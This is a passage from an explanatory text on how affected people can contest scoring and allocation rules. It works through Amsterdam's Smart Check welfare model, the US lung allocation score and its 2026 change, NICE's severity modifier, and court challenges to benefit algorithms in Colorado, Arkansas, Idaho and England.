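Some critics say developers often consult people after making the main choices. Amsterdam had been working on Smart Check for about two years before it met the Participation Council. It told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, felt that she and her colleagues were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

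Developers can argue that people need something concrete to discuss, and the members could object to year of birth because the city had a list of variables to show them. That justifies holding a meeting once a draft exists, but the city could have asked whether to score welfare applicants at all before it had one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved. If he was right, asking earlier would not have produced agreement, but the city would have heard the objection before spending most of the roughly €500,000 it put into the project.

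Participation also takes time and effort, often from people with little of either to spare. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) makes a related point about explanations and privacy notices, which leave users to work out what their actions will lead to in complex systems. A welfare recipient who spends an evening studying risk scores is doing work that benefits the city, and may get nothing in return.

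Organisations can pay participants or let representatives take part on their behalf. Amsterdam did both to some extent. Its 2024 decision to abolish the Participation Council provided for a monthly allowance to former members while they wound up the council's business (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check. Payment does not solve the problem of representation, however, because 15 people cannot speak for all of the roughly 35,000 who receive welfare in the city. A group chosen to represent welfare recipients also might not include many full-time parents, for whom the corrected model was worse.

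Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi raised a more basic difficulty in a 2020 paper on assigning pupils to schools. Designers often ask people to state their preferences among a fixed set of options, then build a system to satisfy those preferences. A family can rank every school without thinking that any of them is good enough, and the ranking doesn't record that opinion. The housing council could make the same mistake by inviting applicants to vote on how many points a year of waiting should earn. C loses at every possible value, so C could vote but would have no chance to raise the issue of household size. The vote would also leave out anyone who thinks the council should spend its effort on building more homes.

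A committee can easily compare and use people's answers when the options are fixed. Designers can also widen the options, as in the WeBuildAI study, where people affected by a food charity's allocation rule helped to build it. Even then, someone decides what the exercise is about. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would have been a different project, which could not have come from adjusting Smart Check's variables or fairness measure.

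Refusing the options also left the Participation Council with no say in how the city corrected the bias, because it took no further part in development after its advice to stop. If its members had stayed, they might have asked about parents, but they would also have made it easier for the city to claim their support.

### The three questions

Affected people can object to how a fairness principle is encoded while the system is being designed, if the developers invite them and open the encoding to discussion. The Participation Council could object to a single variable or to the whole project, a far wider range of objections than an appeal would have allowed.

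Its members also saw the variables and the bias analysis, and Amsterdam later gave journalists several versions of the model. But nobody could have told the members in 2021 how the corrected model would treat women in 2023. Some effects of an encoding appear only when an organisation uses it, so affected people need another chance to object after launch.

The people who heard the objections could change the rule, and they did remove variables. They could also decide which objections to accept, because the Participation Council was only advisory. A housing committee would have the same discretion if it invited C to a meeting, listened to the case for counting household size and then voted for severity plus years.

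## Public comment on scoring rules for donor lungs and costly medicines

When the housing committee invites C to a meeting, it also decides whom to leave out. In a public comment process, the authority publishes a rule, anyone may respond in writing before a deadline, and the authority reads the responses before making a final decision. If the council opened its formula to public comment, B could defend it as easily as A and C could criticise it, though the committee would still make the final decision.

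Patients, doctors and charities have used this process to argue about two scoring rules with much higher stakes. One determines who is offered a donor lung in the United States, and the other affects which expensive medicines the health service in England will pay for.

### From zones to a single score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. A committee of lung specialists and patient representatives proposes rules for lungs, and the OPTN's Board of Directors adopts them.

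Between 2005 and 2023 the network used a score that *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* gives as 100 × (*P* − 2*W* + 730) / 1,095. Here *P* is the number of days the patient is expected to live in the first year after a transplant, and *W* is the number expected in the next year without one. A patient expected to live 300 days with a transplant and 30 without one scores 88.6, while a patient expected to live 330 days with a transplant and 300 without one scores 42. The weight of 2 on *W* made urgency count twice as much as expected survival after the transplant.

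This score ranked people only within groups. *Identical versus compatible blood typing* explains that the first groups were patients with the donor's blood type within 250 miles of the donor's hospital. A patient just outside that radius waited behind people inside it, even if those people were much less ill.

In March 2023 the network replaced the groups with a single total, the composite allocation score. The patient with the most points for a particular pair of lungs gets the first offer. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the 2026 proposal that people commented on.

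| What earns points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| High expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being hard to match, because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency, which depends on distance | 10 | 15 |

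The committee had consulted the public about this design long before adopting it. It published a concept paper in 2019 and considered further factors that commenters suggested. From August to October 2020 it invited comments again and asked people to rank the priorities. Alcorn (2020), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, separates the choice of a rating scale for each factor, which converts a patient's blood type or distance into a share of the available points, from the choice of a weight for each factor.

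Data can help set the rating scales. For example, records show how much harder it is to find lungs for a very short patient than for one of average height, so the committee could base the points for height on that difference. But Alcorn describes how much weight to give biological disadvantage, compared with urgency or efficiency, as a "values laden question".

Some choices from that period matter to the later dispute. The committee rejected the approach in the council's Rule 2 by leaving waiting time out of the score and using it only to break ties. It also considered giving points for a short journey on medical grounds, since lungs deteriorate without a blood supply. The analysis found no relationship between distance and how long recipients survived, but the data don't cover the riskiest journeys because hospitals turn down lungs when they expect the delay to cause problems. The points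 for distance therefore reflect cost and logistics more than the recipient's health.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of national and multicentre studies, reports that early results under the new score included more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss in short-term survival after surgery. It also reports longer journeys and continuing disadvantages for patients with blood type O.

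### The correction for blood type O

Patients with type O blood normally need type O lungs, while patients with other blood types can also use them. The old groups protected type O patients by putting people with the donor's blood type first. The 2023 score dropped that protection, and type O patients started getting fewer transplants.

In a personal comment sent in 2026, Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, writes that the simulations had underestimated this effect. OPTN corrected the score in September 2023. According to OPTN (2025), the correction changed the rating scale for blood type but not the weights. After that, type O patients could get all five points available for blood type.

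A commenter who checked only the weights would have missed both the problem and the correction. Even after the correction, the lung committee was still discussing access for type O patients in October 2025.

### The case for an emergency change

After a donor dies, a local organisation offers the lungs to patients in score order. Its staff sometimes skip people on the list, which the network calls "allocation out of sequence". About 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024. In October 2025 HRSA reported that the practice had increased when the new score came in, and the Board asked the lung committee for changes to the score.

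HRSA's explanation was that the score had made the list harder to work through. OPTN (2025) reports that the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list rose from roughly 8 to 15. The first hospital has an hour to answer, and each later patient's hospital has half an hour. Reaching the twentieth patient can therefore take about 11 hours. Lists with more hospitals near the top also had more skipping. HRSA added that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, but not in the West.

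HRSA representatives also said the change was needed to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act, and that legal costs were taking money away from patients. They estimated that skipping had affected about 90% of people on the waiting lists for all organs.

Committee members doubted the explanation. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before staff had contacted many hospitals, and a few local organisations accounted for most of it. Some skipping was hard to avoid, for example when a surgeon turned down the lungs at the last minute. Several members preferred to enforce the existing rule. Skipping had also started to decline without any change to the score.

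The committee could simulate how a new score would affect patients but not whether staff would follow it more often, because that depends on human behaviour. It compared three new rating scales for distance, each with its own weight. The results are in OPTN (2025).

| Option | Weight on efficiency | Hospitals in first 25 places (median) | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scale | 10% | 16 | Baseline |
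| Scale 1: points fall to 50% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Scale 2: points fall to 25% over the same range | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Scale 3: as scale 2, with full points for the first 100 miles | 10% | 15 | Begin to rise |

All three options shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. Having two fewer hospitals in the first 25 places is a small improvement, since the number of hospitals in those places had almost doubled in 2023. Staff from the registry that analyses transplant data thought the change might even increase skipping, because hospitals would try to make up for the reduced access of their short and type O patients.

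HRSA suggested reviewing the effects after about two months. A committee member asked whether the change could be reversed if it had harmed a group of patients by then, and an attendee said the policy could be withdrawn or another part of it adjusted. The registry's staff warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a statistically significant change to appear so soon. Patients might also survive the longer wait but be much sicker by surgery, which a count of deaths would not capture.

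On 17 November, twelve members voted to make no change while the committee monitored the trend, and the record shows no votes for the other options. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if they had to. Nine chose scale 2 with a weight of 15%, and three abstained.

The Board met three days later. According to OPTN (2025), the Board heard that skipping was close to its level before the 2023 score, but members discussed whether the improvement would last once people stopped watching so closely. That worry was reasonable, though it would also apply to any improvement after the score changed. The Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the efficiency weight to 15% as an emergency action, which allowed it to hold the public comment period afterwards. OPTN (2026) describes the action as a response to an HRSA directive.

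### What five more points do

To make room for the extra five points, the network multiplied every other weight by 85/90. The 25 points for urgency became 23.61, and the 5 for blood type became 4.72. The ratios between these other factors stayed the same, but each now counted for less relative to distance.

Suppose one patient has 60 of the 90 other points and 2 of the 10 for efficiency, and another has 56 and 5.

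| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| First patient | 60 + 2 = 62 | 60 × 85/90 + 2 × 1.5 = 59.7 |
| Second patient | 56 + 5 = 61 | 56 × 85/90 + 5 × 1.5 = 60.4 |

The second patient now gets the first offer, although neither patient's condition has changed. An efficiency point used to offset one point from the other factors, and now it offsets about 1.59. The second patient's three-point lead in efficiency therefore offsets almost 4.8 points from the other factors, enough to overcome a four-point deficit there.

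This is only an illustration, and it holds the efficiency scale fixed. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the network also replaced its two distance scales with a single new one. The vice chair had said that under the old scales everyone within 1,000 nautical miles got about 70% of the points. If the new scale follows scale 2, a patient at a hospital 1,000 miles from the donor would go from about 7 points to 3.75, while one next door would go from 10 to 15. The gap between them would grow from 3 points to 11.25. The new weight alone would have widened it only to 4.5, so on these rough figures the change in scale matters much more than the change in weight. The Board's resolution states the 15% weight but not the distances.

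### What the commenters objected to

The new score took effect in May 2026, and the public could comment until 3 July. By then patient groups had been objecting for months. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates* includes a letter of 24 February with four questions: when the public could comment, when the change would start, how the Board had considered the committee's advice, and why it was changing the score when skipping seemed to have largely resolved itself. Seventeen other patient groups supported the letter.

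The foundation then joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in a campaign for public comments. It offered a template that took about a minute to send, with space for senders to explain why the issue mattered to them. Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation reported nearly 350 submissions through its website and hoped for more than 500.

The template objects to the lack of public comment before the change, the limited modelling, the possible increase in deaths and the Board's decision to override its own experts. It calls the committee's opposition unanimous, which matches the recorded vote, but doesn't mention that nine members chose scale 2 as a fallback. It also says the Board took five points from categories describing a patient's medical condition, but some of those points came from the priority for children and past donors, and about 1.4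 came from urgency.

The personal passages sometimes contained information that the template did not. Donna Appell wrote for the Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network, which represents people with a rare disease that causes severe bleeding and, in several forms, lung scarring. These patients often need platelet transfusions, which can give them antibodies that rule out many donors. A lower weight on antibodies would therefore affect them more than most patients. Someone sorting the comments by opening paragraph could easily file hers with the duplicates.

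Other commenters pointed out gaps in the evidence. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a laboratory that tests whether donors and patients are compatible, found no modelling for patients with high antibody levels. The committee had faced a similar gap when a member asked about remote hospitals, because the researchers had not labelled hospitals as urban or rural.

Two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that the change would hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who may need offers from further away. They also complained that the score already gives too much weight to long-term survival, which tends to favour younger patients. But the change also reduced that weight, so its overall effect on older patients is hard to predict without a simulation.

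One parent commented that their daughter had to travel more than five hours to another state for her transplant. The score does not count that journey, because it measures the distance from the donor's hospital to the transplant hospital. Still, patients at a transplant hospital with few donors nearby would lose points wherever they lived.

LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs from donors, accepted that the Board could overrule the committee but asked the Board to explain why it had done so. LifeLink took no position on the weights. Its executive director, Darren Lahrman, is a member of the Board.

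For part of the comment period, people could not read one another's new comments. A Board member pointed out on 5 June that none had appeared since 22 May. According to OPTN (2026), HRSA traced this to a fault in how the website split comments into pages, and told its contractors to fix it.

### Rival ways to find five points

Most campaign letters asked the Board to restore the old weights. Sinha wanted that too, but he proposed that if the Board insisted on 15% for efficiency, it should take all five points from the priority for children. An attendee at a committee meeting had earlier suggested taking points from expected survival after a transplant, since that would probably not increase deaths on the waiting list.

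| Factor | Before the change | Proportional cut | Sinha's alternative | All from post-transplant survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.61 | 25 | 25 |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | 23.61 | 25 | 20 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.17 | 15 | 15 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 | 15 | 20 |
| Past donation | 5 | 4.72 | 5 | 5 |
| Efficiency | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A proportional cut is an encoding choice like the others, though it may look neutral. It weakens the protection for type O patients that the network had strengthened only two years earlier. Sinha points out that nobody has published an analysis of the three blood type changes together.

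His own proposal could also disadvantage children. He argues that 15 points would still give them an insurmountable lead, but an adult far enough ahead on urgency and the other factors could overcome it. The committee's simulations had already shown slightly fewer transplants for children under all three new scales. His version would not change which of the two adults in the illustration ranks first, because the second would still lead by 63.5 to 63.

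Sinha would rather improve efficiency without changing these weights. For example, the network could predict which hospitals will refuse certain lungs and take that into account when deciding the order of offers. The committee had similar ideas, such as making offers in batches, and some filters it had designed were still awaiting approval.

### The severity modifier in England

The lung network asked for comments after its new weights took effect. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on whether treatments are worth their cost, consulted before it introduced its severity modifier in 2022. The modifier is based on the principle that a health gain should count for more when it goes to someone with a severe illness.

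NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. NICE judges the severity of a disease by the shortfall, meaning the QALYs that patients lose to it under current treatment. It looks at both the number and the proportion lost, and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

| QALYs lost | Proportion lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
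|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If NICE would normally pay up to £30,000 for one QALY, it would pay up to £36,000 in the middle band and £51,000 in the top one.

The modifier replaced a rule that gave extra weight to treatments at the end of life, mainly for patients with less than two years to live. A 60-year-old who could expect 14 more QALYs in good health but has only 1 left because of cancer has lost 13, or 93%, and gets a weight of 1.2. A 30-year-old who has 3 left instead of 22 has lost 19 and gets a weight of 1.7. The modifier favours the 30-year-old, who has lost more, whereas the old rule would probably have favoured the 60-year-old, who is closer to death. Both rules are defensible ways to encode the idea that severe illness should count for more.

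NICE consulted on the case for changing its methods in 2020 and on detailed proposals in 2021. It designed the severity weights to keep the total extra value given to severe diseases about the same as under the old rule. Patient groups could argue for a higher weight for their own disease, but within that limit another group would have to get less. The lung score has the same constraint because its weights must add up to 100.

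The dispute became much more public in 2024, when NICE declined to recommend Enhertu for HER2-low advanced breast cancer. The disease fell into the middle band, whereas the old end-of-life rule would probably have allowed a weight of up to 1.7. The manufacturers and the charity Breast Cancer Now blamed the modifier, and NICE blamed the price. Either a higher weight, which NICE controlled, or a lower price, which the manufacturers controlled, could have made the drug acceptable.

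An objection to the modifier itself belongs in a consultation on NICE's general manual, which sets the bands and weights that the committee has to apply to every drug. An appeal would have been a poor way to settle this, because even a successful one would not normally change the bands or weights. NICE allows appeals on the grounds that it acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence. A company could argue, for example, that the committee had miscalculated the shortfall for one drug.

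NICE reviewed the modifier in 2024 and concluded that it was working as intended. In December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's usual limit would rise from £20,000–30,000 per QALY to £25,000–35,000. This raises the maximum for a drug in the middle band from £36,000 to £42,000 per QALY. The change makes it easier for drugs in every band to win approval, but it does not address the complaint that advanced breast cancer is in the wrong band.

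### Whether comments change rules

Research on US federal agencies suggests that comments can change rules, but some commenters have much more influence than others. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the final versions. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted but did not appear to do the same for other groups.

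It is hard to tell from such comparisons whether the comments caused the changes. An agency may have already planned a change, or a company may have made the same argument privately. Businesses can also afford lawyers and analysts, so their comments may contain more that an agency can use. In *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (2005), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that members of the public raised relevant concerns but usually wrote less sophisticated comments, and that agencies were more likely to accept sophisticated ones.

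Agencies do not usually treat comments as votes, so sending 500 copies of a template letter does little to strengthen its argument. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider using software to group identical comments. Grouping saves time and makes it harder for an organised campaign to crowd out other comments, but it works badly for letters like Appell's unless someone also reads the part that differs from the other letters.

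The number of letters shows that many patients and families object to trading medical priority for shorter journeys, which is a value judgement, but it cannot show whether the new lung score will increase deaths. The people who write in are not a random sample. Patients who are too ill to write, and those who would benefit from the change without knowing it, are probably underrepresented.

None of this research concerns the lung network, whose Board differs from an ordinary federal agency. The network's own record is mixed. Its committee considered suggestions from the 2019 comments when choosing factors for the score, but the design was still unfinished then. Commenters in 2026 were asking the Board to reverse a decision it had already made by 30 votes to 2.

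### The three questions

| | US lung score | NICE severity modifier |
|---|---|---|
| May a contestant object to the encoding? | Yes, but in 2026 only after the change had taken effect | Yes, in the consultations of 2020 and 2021, but not usually in an appeal about one drug |
| Can they learn enough to object? | The weights are public, but there was no modelling for some of the affected groups | The bands and weights are public, but the discounts that companies offer are often secret |
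| Can whoever hears the objection change the rule? | Yes, the Board can | Yes, NICE can change its manual |

Public comment therefore gives better answers than an appeal to all three questions, although neither body has to agree with the commenters.

The Board's resolution gives them one protection. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment, so the old weights return if the Board does nothing. The twelve months run from the date the change took effect, which suggests it expires in May 2027, a year after the new scores came into use, though counting from the vote would give November 2026. The Board's agenda for 20 August 2026, published by OPTN (2026), had no item on the lung score. It included a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which the Board planned to put out for public comment in September, this time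 before adopting it.

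## Challenging a rule in court

The patients who objected to the new lung score could ask the Board to restore the old weights, but the Board was free to refuse. A court can order a public body to stop using a rule, but it needs a legal reason, and disagreeing with the weights is not usually enough.

Contestants in the cases below argued that the authority had adopted or applied its rule without the proper procedure, that the rule was irrational, or that the authority had misread the principle behind it. Judges decide for themselves what procedure the law requires and what a legal principle means. When someone calls a rule irrational, however, English judges ask only whether a reasonable authority could have adopted it.

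### Rules made by programmers

American law has traditionally used one procedure for decisions about individuals and another for general rules. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear property owners before imposing a special tax that depended on facts about each of them. In 1915 the Court refused a hearing to people who objected to an across-the-board tax, because when a rule covers many people, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it. Government agencies usually make general rules through a process called rulemaking, which includes public comment in place of individual hearings.

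In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argues that automated systems make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards that normally apply to either. Programmers often change a policy when they translate it into code, even if they don't mean to. The changed version applies to everyone, so it is in effect a new rule. Nobody has published it for public comment, and the programmers have neither the legal authority nor the expertise to make policy.

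Her main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some errors helped people, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and staff sometimes entered made-up data to get around its errors. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007.

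Hearings were a poor way to find such errors. Citron points out that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right, and that an expert who could show otherwise is expensive. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to examine the code and the claimant has lost $3,000. The fee is hard to justify for one hearing, but if the same error has cost 1,000 people $3,000 each, the fee comes to $20 a person.

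Colorado's errors were fairly easy to prove once someone compared the code with the statute. Citron's argument may matter more when the code doesn't conflict with a statute. If a programmer adds the severity column to the years column because they are next to each other, there is no statute to prove the choice wrong, and public debate is the only check on it.

An agency could reply that its code only interprets an existing rule, and US law does not require public comment on interpretations. It could also argue, correctly, that it cannot consult the public on every line of a large program, but it could still consult on the few choices that decide who gets what, such as how much weight to give a year of waiting.

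### Arkansas: a rule adopted without proper notice

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people on low incomes with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Chief Justice John Dan Kemp (2017), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, describes how the state changed the way it allocated this help. For about seventeen years, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours, up to 56. From January 2016, an algorithm placed each person in one of 23 tiers based on the answers to a 286-question assessment. Each tier had a fixed number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81, and nurses could not move someone to a different tier even if they thought the assigned one was wrong.

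Seven people whose hours had fallen by an average of 43% sued in January 2017. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated.

The plaintiffs argued that the department had not told the public what it was doing, rather than that 19 hours was too few or that the algorithm measured need badly. Arkansas law requires an agency to give 30 days' notice of a new rule and describe its substance or the issues involved. The department's notice announced a merger of two programmes and a higher rate of pay for personal care, but did not mention the algorithm. The algorithm appeared in the proposed rule, in a 242-page packet. A letter to recipients in December 2015 read, "You will continue to receive the same services."

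The department replied that it had substantially complied with the law, that the plaintiffs knew about the rule, and that they should have used its own appeals process first. The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, found that an appeal would have been futile. In February 2017 he ordered the department not to reassess the seven plaintiffs or cut their hours under the new system, and the state's Supreme Court upheld this order nine months later. The Supreme Court considered only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win their claim about notice and would suffer serious harm while they waited, not whether the algorithm was fair.

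In May 2018 Griffen banned the department from using the method for anybody "unless or until it is properly promulgated", meaning formally adopted under the correct procedure. Within days the department adopted the same method as an emergency rule, which required no public notice. Griffen called this a "manufactured emergency", blocked the rule and held the department in contempt.

The judges in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp and Womack, 2019) disagreed about whether the department was in contempt for adopting the method through an emergency procedure. Justice Shawn Womack, writing for the majority, reasoned that Griffen's order banned the method only until the department properly adopted it, and that the emergency procedure was a proper way to do so. Kemp dissented, pointing out that the official who signed the statement justifying the emergency had testified that she knew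 of no facts to support it. Kemp had the better account of what the department was trying to do, but the majority's reading shows how easily an authority can get around an order about procedure. A judge who wants the public to have a say should state in the order that the authority must consult the public before using the method again.

After Griffen blocked the emergency rule, the department finally asked for public comments and held five hearings around the state, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. It then adopted a permanent rule that used the same algorithm. The new rule took effect on 1 October 2018, according to Womack's separate judgment in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), and Griffen lifted his ban a week later. The plaintiffs had won on procedure, but the department could now use the algorithm again.

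In January 2019 the department switched to a different method, although no court had ordered it to. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which had represented the plaintiffs, soon heard from about 30 people who had lost their place in the programme because the new assessment found their needs either too extensive or not extensive enough.

The ban also affected people who had no complaint. By May 2016 the algorithm had cut hours for 47% of recipients but raised them for 43%. Like B in the housing example, the people who gained hours had no reason to sue, and the plaintiffs had no reason to defend those gains for them. When Griffen lifted the ban, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment. The plaintiffs' lawyer blamed the department for the backlog because he believed it could have gone back to using nurses.

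### Idaho: budgets that nobody could check

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an individual budget for their care. The 2012 *Memorandum Decision & Order* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes how an assessor filled out an inventory of each person's needs by hand and copied it into a computer form with fields such as "Feeding" and "Toileting". The state's software, called the budget tool, then calculated how much Medicaid would pay towards each need.

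In July 2011 the state changed the variables, weights and constant in the tool's formula, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. Many people's budgets fell. They could appeal, but their letters gave the new amount without the reason for the reduction, so they did not know what to dispute. They could not tell whether the state thought they needed less help or had changed what it paid for the same needs.

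The plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* sued in 2012, arguing that these letters violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person is entitled to. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ordered the state to restore earlier budgets until it could explain the cuts properly. Judge Lynn Winmill rejected the new letter the state proposed. The court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) found that people could not challenge reductions effectively because the letter did not explain them.

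A later version of the letter listed factors that might have affected a person's budget. Winmill rejected this version too, because it did not tell each person "which combination of factors" had changed theirs, according to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). He also let the case proceed as a class action and extended the order to everyone who went through the budgeting process. This restored about $16 million in assistance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014). The state appealed, and a federal appeals court upheld the wider order, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

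The class action partly solved the cost problem that Citron identified, because the plaintiffs could examine the tool once on behalf of everyone. They found it was unreliable. Richard Eppink, one of their lawyers, said in a 2017 interview with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the state had built the formula from past records but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps.

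In March 2016 Winmill held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). The ruling went further than the Arkansas one because it covered how the tool worked as well as how the state had announced the change. But Winmill did not choose a better formula. A judge can find that a budget built on bad data is arbitrary without deciding how much help with eating should count compared with nursing.

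The two sides then settled, and the state agreed to develop a new system with input from participants and their families. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists other terms: clearer letters, a written standard for what a person must show to get a higher budget, and a right to copy the assessor's scoring book. A copy of the book would let a participant find a mistake that no letter mentioned.

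According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court approved the settlement in 2016, but the state has still not put a fair new system in place. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps it supervise a case, to speed things up. ACLU of Idaho represents the plaintiffs, so it is not neutral about what is fair, but the delay is not in doubt. Pi and colleagues, whose 43 disputes include both American cases, advise people challenging a rule to treat carrying out the change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure after they win.

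The procedural ground suits people who cannot prove that a rule is unfair, because they need only show that the authority skipped a required step. If the housing council had adopted severity plus years after announcing only "updated application forms", C might get a court to set the rule aside. The council could then publish the formula, read C's comments and adopt it again. C would have gained a chance to persuade the committee, but the court would not have ordered the committee to count household size.

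### The House of Lords and Newham's waiting list

*R (Ahmad) v Newham* closely resembles the housing example. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided it in 2009. English law required councils to give "reasonable preference" to certain groups, including people who were homeless, lived in overcrowded housing or needed to move for medical reasons. Newham, a borough in east London, put applicants from these groups into one priority category. They bid for available homes, and each home usually went to the bidder who had waited longest. The council made separate direct offers in a small number of very urgent cases.

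Newham therefore used need to decide who entered the priority category and waiting time to rank the people in it. If A, B and C were all in that category and bid for the same home, B would get it, having waited five years. C would come second, and A, who has the most severe problem, would come last.

Ahmad was in the priority category and argued that the scheme was unlawful because it did not rank people within that category by how badly they needed to move. Someone with several serious problems could wait behind someone with only one. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Lords unanimously ruled for the council.

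Their first reason was the wording of the statute. It required councils to prefer the listed groups over everybody else, but not to rank people within those groups. It allowed, but did not require, extra preference for urgent cases. The scheme therefore broke no higher rule, so Ahmad had to show that it was irrational.

The House of Lords held that Newham council could rank applicants with a priority need by how long they had waited, rather than by how great their need was. To rank them by need, the council would have to compare very different hardships and repeat the exercise whenever someone fell ill or had a baby. Waiting time is easy for the council to record and for applicants to check. The Lords also allowed Newham to set aside a small share of homes for existing tenants without a priority need, because a tenant who moves leaves another home empty for someone else.

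Lord Neuberger added that judges should rarely intervene in how councils prioritise people who need housing. Setting priorities takes local knowledge and political judgement, and judges see only the case in front of them. This argument is strong because a court that moved Ahmad up the list would move down other families, who had not explained their circumstances to the court.

Ahmad also had a strong argument, since many people would say that a family with three serious problems needs a home more than a family with one. The Lords did not claim otherwise. They held that Newham's scheme was lawful, which left open whether another scheme would be better.

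### A benefit calculation that no reasonable minister would keep

Eleven years later, the Court of Appeal found a calculation rule irrational in *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020). Universal Credit is a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. The government calculates it for monthly periods that start on the same date each month, and counts the wages a person receives in each period. The four claimants were single mothers whose employers paid them at or near the end of each month. If payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the employer paid early, so one period could include two months' wages and the next none.

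This did not even out. The benefit falls as earnings rise, but some claimants, including parents, have an allowance they can earn each month without any reduction. A month without wages wastes that allowance. Suppose someone earns £1,000 a month, has a monthly allowance of £200, loses 63p of benefit for each pound above it, and would get £1,200 in benefit if she earned nothing.

| | First month | Second month | Total benefit |
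|---|---|---|---|
| One payday in each month | £696 | £696 | £1,392 |
| Both paydays in the first month | £66 | £1,200 | £1,266 |

She does the same work for the same wages but loses £126, which is 63% of one unused allowance. She also has to live on very little benefit in the first month, when she may not realise that her second wage packet has to last longer.

The High Court ruled for the women in 2019 by reading the regulations in a way that avoided the problem. The Court of Appeal thought the wording did not allow this, but held that the minister had acted irrationally by refusing to fix such a specific problem. Lady Justice Rose acknowledged that the threshold for irrationality is very high. The government argued that an automated system needs clear rules and that exceptions cost money. Lady Justice Rose accepted that clear rules have value, but the problem affected many people, depended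 on how dates happened to fall and worked against the benefit's aim of making work pay. A narrow correction would not have undermined the rest of the system.

The court left it to the minister to write that correction. New regulations in November 2020 let officials move a wage payment to a different period, so that people paid monthly would normally have one in each period.

Johnson won where Ahmad had lost largely because nobody could defend the result of the rule Johnson challenged. A council can explain why five years of waiting should count for more than a worse problem today, but the government did not claim that a woman should get less benefit because her payday fell on a Sunday. It argued only that preventing this would be inconvenient.

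The boundary is sometimes less clear. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), a woman lost on facts that many people would find hard to distinguish from Johnson's. Her employer paid her every four weeks, and a cap limited her benefits in most months because the calculation counted only four weeks' pay. She would have escaped the cap if she had received the same yearly wage in monthly payments. A High Court judge found this irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

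### India's reserved posts for women

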